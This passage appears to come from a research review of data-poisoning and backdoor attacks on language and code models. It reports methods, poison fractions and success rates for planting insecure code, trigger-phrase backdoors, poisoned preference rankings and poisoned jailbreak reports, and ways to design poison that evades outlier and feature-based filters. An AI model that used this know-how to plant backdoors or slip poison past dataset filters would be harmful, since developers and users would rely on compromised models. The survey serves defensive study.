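An attacker needs no special trigger to poison a model that writes code from English descriptions, because the request itself can serve as the trigger. In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023) trained three models on short Python snippets paired with descriptions. They replaced some of the safe snippets with insecure ones that did the same job, and left the descriptions unchanged.

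With 20 poisoned pairs, 2.9% of the dataset, two pretrained models wrote insecure code for 12–41% of the relevant requests, depending on the kind of weakness. A model trained from scratch did so for 6–9%. Without poisoning, none of the models wrote insecure code. With up to 40 poisoned pairs, just under 6% of the data, the highest rate of insecure code reached about 81%.

These percentages understate the poison's share of the relevant examples. The dataset had 823 pairs, and two of the three groups of weaknesses had 73 relevant pairs each. The test set used 33 from each group, which would leave about 40 for training. If so, 20 poisoned pairs made up about half of the relevant training pairs, and 40 made up nearly all of them. As with Nightshade, the attack depends on that share. A large code corpus would contain far more secure examples, so the same number of poisoned pairs would make up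 a smaller share.

### Duplicates, licences and tests

Aghakhani and colleagues removed duplicates from their GitHub files before they added the poison, so they did not test whether deduplication would have stopped it. Deduplication might have removed most of the poison, because their 160 poisoned files were 16 near-identical copies of each of ten originals. A filter that kept one copy of each would have left ten files. Schuster and colleagues started from 800 different files, which would be harder to catch this way, although they reused the same files for their harmless examples. Aghakhani and colleagues expect that an attacker could vary the copies enough to get them past the filter.

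A repository's size is a poor sign of poisoning. The 800 poisoned files in Schuster's attack together contained about 180,000 lines on average, and only 1.5% of repositories were that big. But repositories above that size supplied 42% of all the lines in the training data, so dropping them would discard too much data. An attacker could also avoid a size filter by spreading the files over several repositories.

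Some developers train only on code whose licence permits reuse, as Salesforce did for one version of CodeGen. An attacker can get past this filter by attaching a permissive licence to a poisoned repository, since owners choose their own licences. The filter may still keep out some poison that owners add to protect their work. *Train in Vain*, a 2026 paper on code datasets, proposes one such method, which leaves the code working and is meant to deter unauthorised training.

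Running a project's tests would catch some crude poison. Schuster and colleagues made sure only that their poisoned files were valid Python and let the programs break, because they thought developers had no effective way to check whether a training file works. But insecure code can pass ordinary tests, which check whether a program does its job, not whether someone can abuse it. Tests also miss poisoned code inside comments, because comments never run.

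A developer can instead try to repair the finished model. Fine-pruning removes the parts of the network that are least active on clean code, then trains the rest on trusted files. In Schuster's data-poisoning tests, it cut the GPT-2 model's insecure first suggestions to 0.1% or less and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. It was less effective against later attacks. After ten passes of clean training, the plain attack still succeeded 55% of the time on one weakness, down from 80%. When Aghakhani and colleagues slipped ten poisoned files into the 10,000 trusted ones, the first three passes brought no improvement. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) takes a different approach, looking for poisoning in the model's vulnerable outputs without inspecting its internals.

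### Would a programmer notice?

An insecure suggestion does harm only if the programmer uses it. Yan and colleagues asked ten people, with an average of 5.7 years of programming experience, to build a small web application with a poisoned assistant that made two insecure suggestions. Nine participants accepted at least one of them. The tenth, who distrusted coding assistants, changed the code slightly but left the flaw in. Six of the ten had a background in security, but this made no measurable difference.

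Ten people are too few to detect anything but a very large difference. The participants also had little reason to be careful, since they were doing a laboratory exercise and did not know the study was about security. They could search the web but could not ask another language model to check the code. In a company, a colleague or an automated scanner might review the code before release. The study makes it plausible that programmers miss such flaws while writing, but it does not show how many of the flaws would reach a finished product.

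The models are another reason for caution, since the largest in these experiments had only 2.7 billion parameters. Most of the researchers fine-tuned small models on already poisoned data and did not give them the post-training that a commercial assistant receives. Newer work tries to make the tests more realistic in other ways. *Poison with Style* (2026) combines generated programs containing five kinds of weakness with real code from public repositories, so that the backdoor also works on code written in authentic styles.

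Programmers also increasingly leave whole tasks to coding agents, which write and run programs. Fewer people may then read each line, although an agent can also run a scanner before handing over the work. The attacks in this section depend on someone using the insecure code, whereas the backdoors that Hu and colleagues studied make a model run the attacker's command directly.

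## What can users, annotators and contractors poison?

After pretraining, developers train language models on prompts, answers and judgements from users, volunteers, hired annotators and outside firms. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) lists three sources of instruction data: existing datasets, text generated by other models and examples that people write or select by hand. These datasets are far smaller than a web crawl, so a few hundred poisoned examples make up a larger share of them. But most contributors control only part of each training example, unlike the author of a web page, who writes the whole text.

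| Channel | What the contributor controls | What the contributor does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations reused for training | Prompts | The model's replies |
| Votes on replies | Prompts and votes | The model's replies |
| Public instruction datasets | Prompts and answers | Whether the maintainers accept them |
| Contracted annotation | Rankings, often prompts, in some jobs answers | The replies to be ranked |
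| Public preference datasets | Prompts, both replies and the ranking | How developers use the dataset |
| Reports of attacks | The text of the attack | The label "unsafe" and any rewriting |

### What is known about Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it had posted racist and other offensive messages. Tay has become the standard example of users poisoning a model through conversation.

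The public evidence that users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay is weaker than the case's reputation suggests. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users who had exploited a vulnerability, but did not describe the vulnerability in its apology. Reporters found that users had produced many of the worst messages by telling Tay to repeat what they typed, which requires no learning. Tay also wrote some offensive replies without such a request, so it may have learned from earlier conversations. Microsoft did not say in its apology whether those conversations changed the model's weights, a store of example replies or something else.

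### Writing both prompts and answers

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, studied poisoning by contributors to public instruction datasets. They fine-tuned models on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets in Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of tasks that anyone can add to. The attacker wanted the model to judge any text that mentions James Bond as positive. The researchers tested this on negative texts that mention him, from thirteen tasks the model had not trained on.

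With 100 falsely labelled examples, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of these texts. With 100 correctly labelled examples the rate was 55.6%, and with 400 it was 77.6%. To find effective examples, the attacker scores existing texts x that contain the trigger phrase:

> score(x) = (number of times the phrase appears in x) − (probability that x is positive, according to a surrogate model)

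Both parts are rescaled to between 0 and 1. For a correct-label attack, the best candidates are positive texts that the surrogate misclassifies as negative. The trigger is then the easiest clue to the correct label, as with the altered pictures of Turner and colleagues.

One hundred examples were about 2% of this small training set, and the model was trained on each one ten times. Later fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset would not require many more examples.

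Wan and colleagues also tried to make a model fail at any task when the phrase appeared. They used 756 training tasks and kept the number of poisoned examples at 756, but varied how many tasks contained them. When two tasks contained all the poison, adding the phrase to a test input lowered the model's score by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. When the poison was spread over 36 tasks, the score fell by 43 to 46 points. A maintainer who limits contributions per task may therefore push an attacker to spread the poison across more tasks, which is more effective.

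Two simple defences reduced misclassification. The first relied on poisoned examples tending to have a high loss early in training, because they do not fit the rest of the data. Removing the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss removed half of the poison, and retraining brought misclassification down to 35.2%. This worked only if the developer measured the loss at the right time, because after six passes through the data the model had learned the poison too, and removing half of the poison would have meant discarding 53.2% of the data. The second defence, stopping training after two passes instead of ten, cut misclassification to 21.4% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5%.

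### Ranking replies that a model wrote

In a common form of preference training, the developer trains a reward model to score replies as annotators would, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write replies that score well. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers an annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a trigger word to them and marks the more harmful reply as better, but cannot write the replies.

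They simulated this with about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, adding the trigger to some prompts and swapping the preferred and rejected replies. The table shows how often a reward model with 7 billion parameters preferred the safer reply when the trigger was present, and whether the trigger then made the trained policy harmful.

| Poisoned comparisons | Share | Reward model prefers the safer reply | Backdoor in the policy |
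|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 73.3% | No |
| 425 | 1% | 42.3% | No |
| 1,276 | 3% | 38.2% | No |
| 1,701 | 4% | 30.4% | No |
| 2,127 | 5% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 4,253 | 10% | 27.2% | Yes, stronger |

Even 212 poisoned comparisons (0.5%) were enough to lower the reward model's figure to 42.5%. Changing the policy took about ten times as many.

The reward model learns directly from the attacker's false rankings, and it gets a comparison wrong as soon as it scores the harmful reply slightly higher. The policy never sees those rankings. It learns from the scores of replies it writes itself, and reinforcement learning also penalises it for moving away from its starting point. In simplified form, training maximises:

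> average reward − β × (distance between the policy and the starting model)

If training reaches the best solution, the odds of a harmful reply become:

> odds after training = odds before training × exp(Δ/β)

Here Δ is the reward for a harmful reply minus the reward for a safe one. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful reply 1% of the time. If Δ equals β, the rate rises only to 2.7%, even though the reward model ranks every such pair wrongly. If Δ is six times β, the rate rises to about 80%. Rando and Tramèr found that more poison increased the reward model's confidence in its wrong rankings, which corresponds to a larger Δ.

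Real training may not get that far. The policy has to write a harmful reply to a prompt with the trigger before it can be rewarded for one, and at 0.5% poison only one prompt in 200 contains the trigger. More poison gives it more opportunities. A second pass of reinforcement learning also gave it more, and 3% poison was then enough for a weaker backdoor. An attack limited to requests about murder also worked at 3%, but mostly on that topic.

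Rando and Tramèr concluded that the poison fraction matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the policy is trained on. But they did not vary the size of the dataset, so their experiments cannot show whether an attacker would need 5% of a larger one. They also assumed that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning. If the developer used fresh prompts, the trigger would never appear during reinforcement learning.

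### Writing the replies as well

Someone who adds comparisons to a public preference dataset can also write the replies being compared. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this to make a model praise or criticise a chosen subject, such as Coca Cola or refugees, without any trigger. They added 3,500 comparisons (1%) to a dataset drawn from Reddit votes and 2,000 (4.6%) to an Anthropic dataset.

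The developer in these experiments also used the preferred replies for supervised fine-tuning, where the poison made up 5.1% and 2.3% of the examples, more than the 1% figure suggests. This fine-tuning explains part of the attack's success, because the policy already mentioned the subject before reinforcement learning began.

For reinforcement learning, the developer had the model write 32 replies to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and trained on it. If 5.3% of replies mention the subject in the way the attacker wants, and these replies are spread evenly across prompts, a set of 32 contains at least one about 82% of the time. If only 0.1% do, the chance is about 3%. In the experiments, every attack succeeded when more than 5.3% of the fine-tuned model's replies did this.

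After three rounds, 18 of 24 attacks had succeeded, where success meant that the wanted replies became more common and reached a rate of at least 10%. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve attempts at praise, the model praised the subject in at least 95% of its replies, even when the question had nothing to do with the subject. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would need a more selective attack.

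A clean reward model used to choose among the poisoned model's replies rarely picked the attacker's replies unless they were already the majority. The researchers recommend that developers get the data for the two stages from different sources.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared 22 models under fixed budgets. In one attack, the attacker altered 3% of an Anthropic preference dataset so that the model would mention a chosen company, politician or issue after a trigger. In a second, the attacker altered 5% of another dataset to make the model less helpful or truthful. The developer used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model.

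The same 3% had very different effects on different models, so a budget's effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another. Averaged over four subjects, it raised mentions by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9b and by 81.9 points in Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were not consistently more or less vulnerable. In Qwen-2.5, the increase was 31 points at 7 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In Llama-2, it dropped from 67 points at 7 billion parameters to 12 at 13 billion.

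### Changing a model with votes

Ordinary users cannot write a model's replies, but they can ask for particular ones. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), an attacker asks a model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then votes for the false one. The random choice matters because a vote can only reinforce a statement the model makes, and has little effect if the model always makes it.

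Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, on 2,000 rated replies, 200 of which came from the attacker. One of the attacker's false claims was that an invented animal, the "wag", exists. In two-option questions, the model chose the false claim 65% of the time, up from 5%. But when simply asked what a wag is, the model gave its original answer, even in tests with up to 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000. With 5,000 out of 10,000, it repeated the false claim in 16% of answers.

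For comparison, the researchers put the false answers directly into the training data, which an ordinary user cannot do, and the model gave the false claim in 93% of open-ended answers. Control over the answer made a large difference.

Votes worked better for insecure code. The poisoned model switched off a standard security check in 60% of open-ended programming answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something the model already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. In two-option questions about false financial news, a model trained with 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 clean ones chose the false option 73% of the time, compared with 34% for an unpoisoned model.

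The main results come from a training method that uses single votes for or against a reply. With DPO instead, the false claim about the animal appeared in only 11% of two-option answers and 5% of open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to the main results, but they are much weaker. The study shows that votes can change more than a model's tone, but not that a few hundred votes could make a commercial chatbot state a false fact.

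### Poison in one stage and in several

Developers usually run these stages one after another, so later training may undo earlier poisoning. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned four models on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which paired a harmful request with a refusal. They added a trigger phrase to 2% of the refusal examples (about 90, or 0.4% of the whole dataset) and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. The models then complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

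Clean preference training reduced this to nearly zero in all four models, whether the developer used DPO or a reward model with reinforcement learning. Poisoning the preference data as well restored the backdoor. With a reward model, poisoning 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect alone, but it worked in the larger models when the fine-tuning data was also poisoned. In the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, even poisoning 10% failed. Rando and Tramèr had succeeded with 5%, but their main experiments also included the poison in supervised fine-tuning. They say the attack works without poisoning that stage.

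With DPO, poisoned comparisons were dangerous even alone. In the smallest model, poisoning 1.5% of them gave a 92.8% success rate. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the comparisons gave 100%, which Sanderson and colleagues present as a better use of the same 1.5% budget. But the refusal and comparison datasets differ in size, so the two attacks did not use the same number of poisoned examples. If the preference data was the full set of about 42,500 comparisons, the split attack used roughly 450 poisoned examples and the comparison-only attack about 640, which makes splitting the poison look even better.

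Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without removing it. Their two-stage attacks do not quite test this, because the preference data was poisoned from the start. Their three-stage test comes closer. A poisoned reward model could not restore the backdoor after poisoned fine-tuning and a clean round of DPO, though poison in the DPO round survived better.

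### Reports that multiply

Companies also learn from attacks on their own systems. When someone finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, the developer can have another model write variants of it and train a safety classifier on them. This method, called Rapid Response, helps the classifier recognise a new kind of attack from a few examples. Anthropic uses it in some of its safeguards.

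*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that using a model to write variants of reported jailbreaks also multiplies any poison in the reports. The attacker controls only the text of some reports, which must still work as jailbreaks to be accepted, and the developer labels everything derived from them "unsafe". The researchers wrote jailbreaks that also manipulated the model into writing training examples of the attacker's choice. Each report became about three examples on average, so the examples from 18 poisoned reports made up roughly 1% of a training set of 6,000.

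That was enough to make an open classifier from Meta block 98% of harmless questions about professional law, or every harmless question in multiple-choice format. Another version made the classifier miss 96% of ordinary harmful requests when they contained a chosen phrase, even though the attacker could not label anything as safe.

A language model that screened the reports caught about 90% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The attack on law questions failed completely when the researchers replaced the model that writes the variants with one trained to resist such manipulation. They expect attackers who adapt to these defences to do better. They tested their own copy of the method, not a company's live system.

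### Limits, agreement and audits

Developers often know who supplied post-training data, which they rarely do with web pages, so they can limit how much each person contributes. With a limit of 100 examples, one person could still supply all the poison in the James Bond experiment. Corrupting Rando and Tramèr's reward model would take three people working together, and changing the policy would take 22. A limit works better for contracted annotators, whose employer can check their identity, than for users who can open many free accounts.

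Rando and Tramèr suggest having one annotator write the prompt and another rank the replies. Suppose 5% of annotators work for the attacker and put the trigger in every prompt they write. If they rank the replies to their own prompts, 5% of all comparisons have the trigger and a false ranking. If the developer assigns each ranking to a random annotator, only 0.25% do. Another 4.75% have the trigger and an honest ranking, which teaches the reward model to ignore the trigger.

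The developer can also ask several people to rank the same replies and investigate anyone who often disagrees with the others. But honest annotators disagree too, and even Rando and Tramèr's clean reward models matched the human choice only 73–77% of the time. Comparing annotators doesn't catch correctly labelled poison, since honest annotators would approve it. Nor does it catch the poisoned jailbreak reports, because they contain real jailbreaks. A checker would have to read the generated variants, where a harmless law question labelled "unsafe" should stand out.

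Audits work best when the developer samples from each contributor separately. If a share q of someone's examples is bad and an auditor checks s of them at random, the chance of drawing at least one bad example is:

> 1 − (1 − q)^s

If 5% of the examples are bad, an auditor who checks 20 at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one, and checking 60 raises the chance to 95%. This assumes that the auditor recognises a bad example on sight. The developer can then review everything else from the person who supplied it, but only if somebody recorded who that was. Fu and colleagues note that model owners usually lack a full history of their preference data. A developer who downloads a public dataset may have no contributor names.

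## Can poisoned data be made to pass dataset filters?

When developers don't know who supplied an example, they have to judge the example itself. Ordinary quality filters remove some poison incidentally. The Dolma 3 filters, for example, removed most of the planted comments. Code scanners also catch undisguised insecure code. Other filters are designed to detect poison, and their developers often report removing nearly all of it.

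Those results depend on whether the attack or the filter was designed first. Researchers usually test a new filter on attacks from earlier papers, whose designers could not have known about it. A real attacker can read about the filter before designing the poison, as Yan and colleagues did when they rewrote insecure code until scanners stopped flagging it. A high detection rate on older attacks is therefore weak evidence that a filter will catch poison designed to evade it.

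### Removing outliers

Poison usually has to differ from clean data to change what a model learns, so an obvious defence is to remove examples that lie far from the rest. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calculated how much general damage an attacker could still do if they knew the filter, the training method and all the clean data. The models were support vector machines, and the defence combined two filters. One removes examples too far from the average of their class, and the other does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class averages.

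Let F be the set of examples that the filters accept, and let ε be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. For any model θ, define:

> U(θ) = average loss of θ on the clean data + ε × highest loss of θ on any example in F

The second term is θ's loss on the worst possible poison, made up of many copies of the one accepted example that θ fits worst. Training minimizes the total loss on the clean and poisoned data, so the trained model's total loss is at most U(θ) for any θ, and so is its loss on the clean data, which is part of that total. Steinhardt and colleagues searched for the θ with the lowest U, which gives the tightest limit. The limit applies to new inputs only if training and test error are close and removing the outliers among the clean examples hardly changes the model.

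They first gave the filters the true class averages, which a real developer would not know. With 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, the error was guaranteed to stay below about 7% for images of the digits 1 and 7, and below about 10% for pictures of dogs and fish. The attacks they tried never raised it above 4%. Film reviews were much easier to attack, with three poisoned reviews per 100 clean ones raising the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review was positive or negative, which gave the attacker many ways to write poisoned reviews that stayed within the filters' limits.

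A real filter has to estimate the class averages from data that contains the poison. With up to five poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, the filters still protected the two image datasets. With 30, the poison shifted the averages so far that the filters accepted examples they should have removed, and the error on the digits rose from 1% to 40%.

### Poison that stays within the limits

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past five kinds of filter. They added a condition to the attacker's two-level problem:

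> Choose P, with |P| ≤ n and every example of P inside F, to maximise J(θ(P))

The filter learns its limits from the poisoned data, so changing the poisoned examples also changes the limits. In principle, the attacker has to alternate between updating the examples and updating the limits. But three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones barely move the class averages, and attacks that used the limits from the clean data worked almost as well.

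Attackers can evade some filters more easily by adding poisoned examples in clusters. One of the five removes any example whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away. A single strange email has no close neighbours, so the filter removes it. If the attacker adds six nearly identical strange emails, each has five close neighbours and the filter keeps them all. Clustering also helps against a filter that removes examples with a high loss, because a model that learns to fit one email in the cluster fits the others too.

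Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker who can produce a model with scattered poison can also produce it with the same amount of poison at just two points, one in each class. The proof covers two-class support vector machines when F, the set of points that pass the filter, is fixed and has a suitable shape. A little random noise makes the copies at each point different enough to get past a filter that removes exact duplicates.

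With three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, the attacks raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% and the error on film reviews from 12% to 29%. Each of the five defences removed 5% of every class, more data than the attacker had added. An older attack that did not use clustering never raised the spam filter's error above 10%.

Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the clean data, the test data and the training method. The poisoned emails were only lists of word counts that might not correspond to any readable sentence, so a person could have spotted them. The filters did protect some data. One of the attacks had almost no effect on the digits at this budget and raised the error on dogs and fish only from 1% to 8%.

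### Filters that use a model's features

A trained model can compute very different features for a clean image and one with a small patch in the corner, even if the patched image is not an outlier in its pixels. Spectral Signatures (2018) and Activation Clustering (2019) are two well-known filters based on this idea. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, then examines the features the model computes for the training images in each class. If the images in a class form two groups, the filter removes the group it classifies as poison.

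Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed that poisoned and clean images form separate groups under six earlier attacks. They suggest that the model has to react to the trigger strongly enough to override everything else in the picture, and that it may also learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to the picture's content.

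They then designed poison to weaken both effects. Some of the pictures with the trigger keep their correct labels, so the model cannot rely on the trigger alone and must also use the rest of the picture. The triggers in the training data are also weaker and more varied than the one the attacker uses later. The table shows the share of mislabelled poison that each filter removed from CIFAR-10. Every attack used 150 mislabelled pictures, about 0.3% of the dataset. SCAn and SPECTRE are later filters of the same type. A blended trigger is a faint image laid over the whole picture.

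| Filter | Ordinary patch | Ordinary blended trigger | Adapted patch | Adapted blended trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 98.0% | 53.8% | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Activation Clustering | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SCAn | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SPECTRE | 100.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% | 6.9% |

SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison in each of the six older attacks and only 0.2% of the clean pictures, so testing it on those attacks alone would have made the problem look nearly solved. After filtering and retraining, however, the adapted patch still succeeded at least 93% of the time and the adapted blended trigger at least 62%. Activation Clustering and SCAn also missed the ordinary blended trigger, which was not designed to evade them.

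To hide the poison, the attacker needed another 150 to 300 correctly labelled pictures with the trigger, and the blended trigger's success rate before filtering fell from 89.0% to 76.5%. The attacker can't simply make up for this with more poison, because the filters began to find the adapted attacks again as the number of mislabelled pictures approached 1,000. Qi and colleagues also found that some difference between poisoned and clean features remained, which a better filter might use.

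### When a backdoor is also a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that no filter can recognise backdoors in general, because a trigger is just another feature of the data. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the model more likely to call it a cat. But a dataset could easily contain many cats in hats without any attacker. ImageNet also has a natural trigger, since adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model label the whole picture "tennis ball". The birthday-cake pictures that Huang and colleagues found in Conceptual Captions may be a similar case.

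A filter therefore has to assume something about the poison or the clean data, and an attacker can try to violate that assumption. Filters based on learned features assume that poisoned examples form a separate group. Some other filters assume that the trigger is small, but a trigger can be a larger object, such as a hat. Others assume that training on poisoned examples does not help the model perform well on clean ones, which may be false if the poisoned examples are correctly labeled.

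Khaddaj and colleagues assumed that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, the one for which each extra training example changes the model's output most. To find it, they trained 100,000 small models per experiment on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and estimated how each training picture affected the output for every other picture. They then looked for a group of pictures that strongly reinforced one another. Removing the most suspicious 10% of the data (20% in one case) and retraining restored accuracy on pictures with the trigger to 83–85% in all eight tests, but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

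These tests used poison fractions of 1.5% to 10%, far more than Qi and colleagues used. In one test with 5% poison, the trigger did not look strong at first, because half of the poison was enough to establish the backdoor fully and the rest made no difference. The researchers solved this by training on smaller parts of the data, but they could see that something was wrong because they knew which pictures were poisoned, and a developer would not know this. An attacker might also accept a weaker backdoor if the filter then picked out a stronger natural feature instead.

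Some triggers are still easier to find. A meaningless string repeated in 250 documents, for example, has no innocent explanation. A developer may also want to fix a natural shortcut such as the tennis ball, whether or not anybody planted it. But removing every example with an unusual feature would also discard clean examples of rare things, which the model needs to learn to recognise those things.

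### A response that is not in the training text

Searching the training data for a suspicious answer works only if the answer is there. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models to give a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appeared in the training text. They used the gradient matching method from *Witches' Brew* to design other texts that push the model's weights in a similar direction to training on the secret prompt and response.

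The method is meant to let a dataset's owner prove that somebody trained a model on the dataset. The owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's most likely next tokens. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens and the responses are random, so a given response token has about a 0.04% chance of being in the top 20 for a model that never saw the poison.

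With 0.003% of the training tokens poisoned, a model with 360 million parameters listed the secret tokens so often that the probability of this happening by chance was about 10⁻¹⁴. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned, that probability was below 10⁻⁵⁵. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change significantly. Putting the secret directly into the training data worked better, but a developer can find such text or block the model from repeating it.

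This attack is still limited. A token in the top 20 is not necessarily the one the model writes, and the responses were random tokens, not false claims or harmful instructions. The secret prompts were also long strings of random tokens that no ordinary user would type. To design the poison, Bouaziz and colleagues had to know the victim's architecture and how it splits text into tokens. They also put the poison straight into the training data, with some texts repeated, so it never went through quality filters or deduplication, which might have removed it.

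### How much poison a filter has to catch

A filter can stop a poisoning attack even if it misses some poisoned examples, as long as fewer remain than the attack needs. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor failed with 100 documents, so a filter that caught 60% of 250 would have stopped it. If the attacker had planted 2,500, the filter would have had to catch 96% to leave 100.

False alarms matter less when a filter removes documents automatically than when people investigate what it flags. In a corpus of 260 million documents, a filter that wrongly flagged 0.2% of them, SPECTRE's rate on CIFAR-10, would discard 520,000 clean documents. The developer could easily spare these, but investigators could hardly read them all to find the 250 poisoned ones.

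Filtering also takes more compute on large datasets. A filter based on learned features needs a model trained on the suspect data. For a large language model, that could mean a second pretraining run or a smaller stand-in. Training 100,000 models is practical only when each one is tiny. The search by Huang and colleagues shows that filtering can work on 2.3 million captioned images, but that dataset is about a hundred times smaller than this corpus.

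### Guarantees from voting

Some defences limit the effect of poisoned examples without trying to detect them, by dividing the training set into separate parts, training one model on each and having the models vote on every input. If a fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself, one added example can affect only one model and so only one vote.

Suppose a developer divides 50,000 pictures into 50 parts and trains one model on each. For a picture of a dog with a yellow square on it, 34 models vote "dog" and 16 vote "truck" (the votes are invented). Each vote the attacker changes from "dog" to "truck" reduces the lead of 18 by two, so eight changes leave the result at 26 to 24 and a ninth produces a tie. An added picture enters only one part and can change at most one vote, so "dog" is safe against any eight added pictures, whatever they look like and however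 much the attacker knows about the defence. Replacing a picture can affect two parts, the one that loses a picture and the one that gains one, so the guarantee covers only four replacements.

The guarantee covers the worst case, so the vote might well remain correct with more poisoned examples than it guarantees. However, each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues note that many features a model needs appear in only a few training examples, so most of the parts would contain too few of those examples. They report that these methods considerably reduce accuracy and can guarantee results only against very small numbers of poisoned examples.

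Using this defense for language models would require each model to be drastically smaller. To guarantee an answer against 250 added documents, the winning option needs a lead of more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 models even if they all agree. Dividing the 260 billion tokens of Souly and colleagues' largest corpus among them leaves about 520 million each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for the full corpus.

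### Exact answers for very small models

The mixed-integer program by Sosnin and colleagues gives guarantees for ordinary training, without splitting the data. The solver searches for more damaging attacks while lowering an upper limit on the damage any allowed attack could do. When the damage from the best attack found equals that limit, the developer knows the worst case exactly.

So far this works only on tiny problems, with linear models trained on 80 to 320 examples. On a dataset of 100 points, the solver found the exact worst case within an hour when the attacker could flip up to five labels. With six or more flips, it ran out of time but still gave a valid upper limit. Earlier approximate methods could not guarantee any accuracy above 0% on the problems tested. A developer who changes the random seed also has to rerun the calculation.

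## Does poison planted in pretraining survive safety training?

Poison that gets past the filters first affects the base model, which is the model as it stands at the end of pretraining. Most people use the model only after post-training, which includes safety training. An attacker who only posts text on the web cannot influence post-training, so the attack succeeds only if the backdoor still works afterwards.

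### Why post-training may miss a backdoor

Clean post-training examples, like clean pretraining text, do not directly correct a backdoor if they never contain its trigger. But they also change the model's general behavior, which can outweigh the trigger's influence.

A toy model shows both possibilities. Log-odds are another way to write a probability, in which 0 stands for 50%, 5 for 99.3% and −5 for 0.7%. Suppose that:

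> log-odds of the attacker's response = b without the trigger, and b + t with it

Suppose, using invented numbers, that b is −3 and t is 8 after pretraining. The model gives the attacker's response 5% of the time without the trigger and 99% of the time with it. Clean post-training data never contains the trigger, so training on it can lower b but cannot change t. If b falls to −5, the backdoor still works 95% of the time. If b falls to −10, it works only 12% of the time, and a developer might think it was gone. But t is still 8, so later training that raised b would bring the backdoor back. Sanderson and colleagues drew a similar conclusion when clean preference training deactivated a backdoor they had planted in fine-tuning.

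A real network uses the same weights for inputs with and without the trigger instead of storing t separately, so clean training can also weaken its response to the trigger. Souly and colleagues saw this when they continued pretraining on clean text.

Post-training also teaches the model a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. The attacker wrote the poison without knowing this template, and a response that the model learned from web pages may not carry over to chats that use it.

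### Sleeper Agents began with fine-tuning

Hubinger and colleagues drew attention to this problem in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which is unrelated to the similarly named attack on image classifiers. They trained backdoors into language models and then tried to remove them with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. Some backdoors survived all three, more often in larger models. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

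Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Their results show that safety training can fail to remove a well-established backdoor, but not that an outsider could establish one through a web crawl. People often cite the work for the broader claim that safety training cannot remove poison. Even backdoors planted in fine-tuning do not always last. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports outcomes ranging from complete erasure to full persistence when developers fine-tune a backdoored agent again.

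### Four goals with 0.1% poison

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data of models they trained from scratch. The models had 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and each was trained on 100 billion tokens. Poison made up 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens, at random positions. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on two clean datasets, one of helpful conversations and one of safe replies, and applied preference training (DPO) using the same two datasets.

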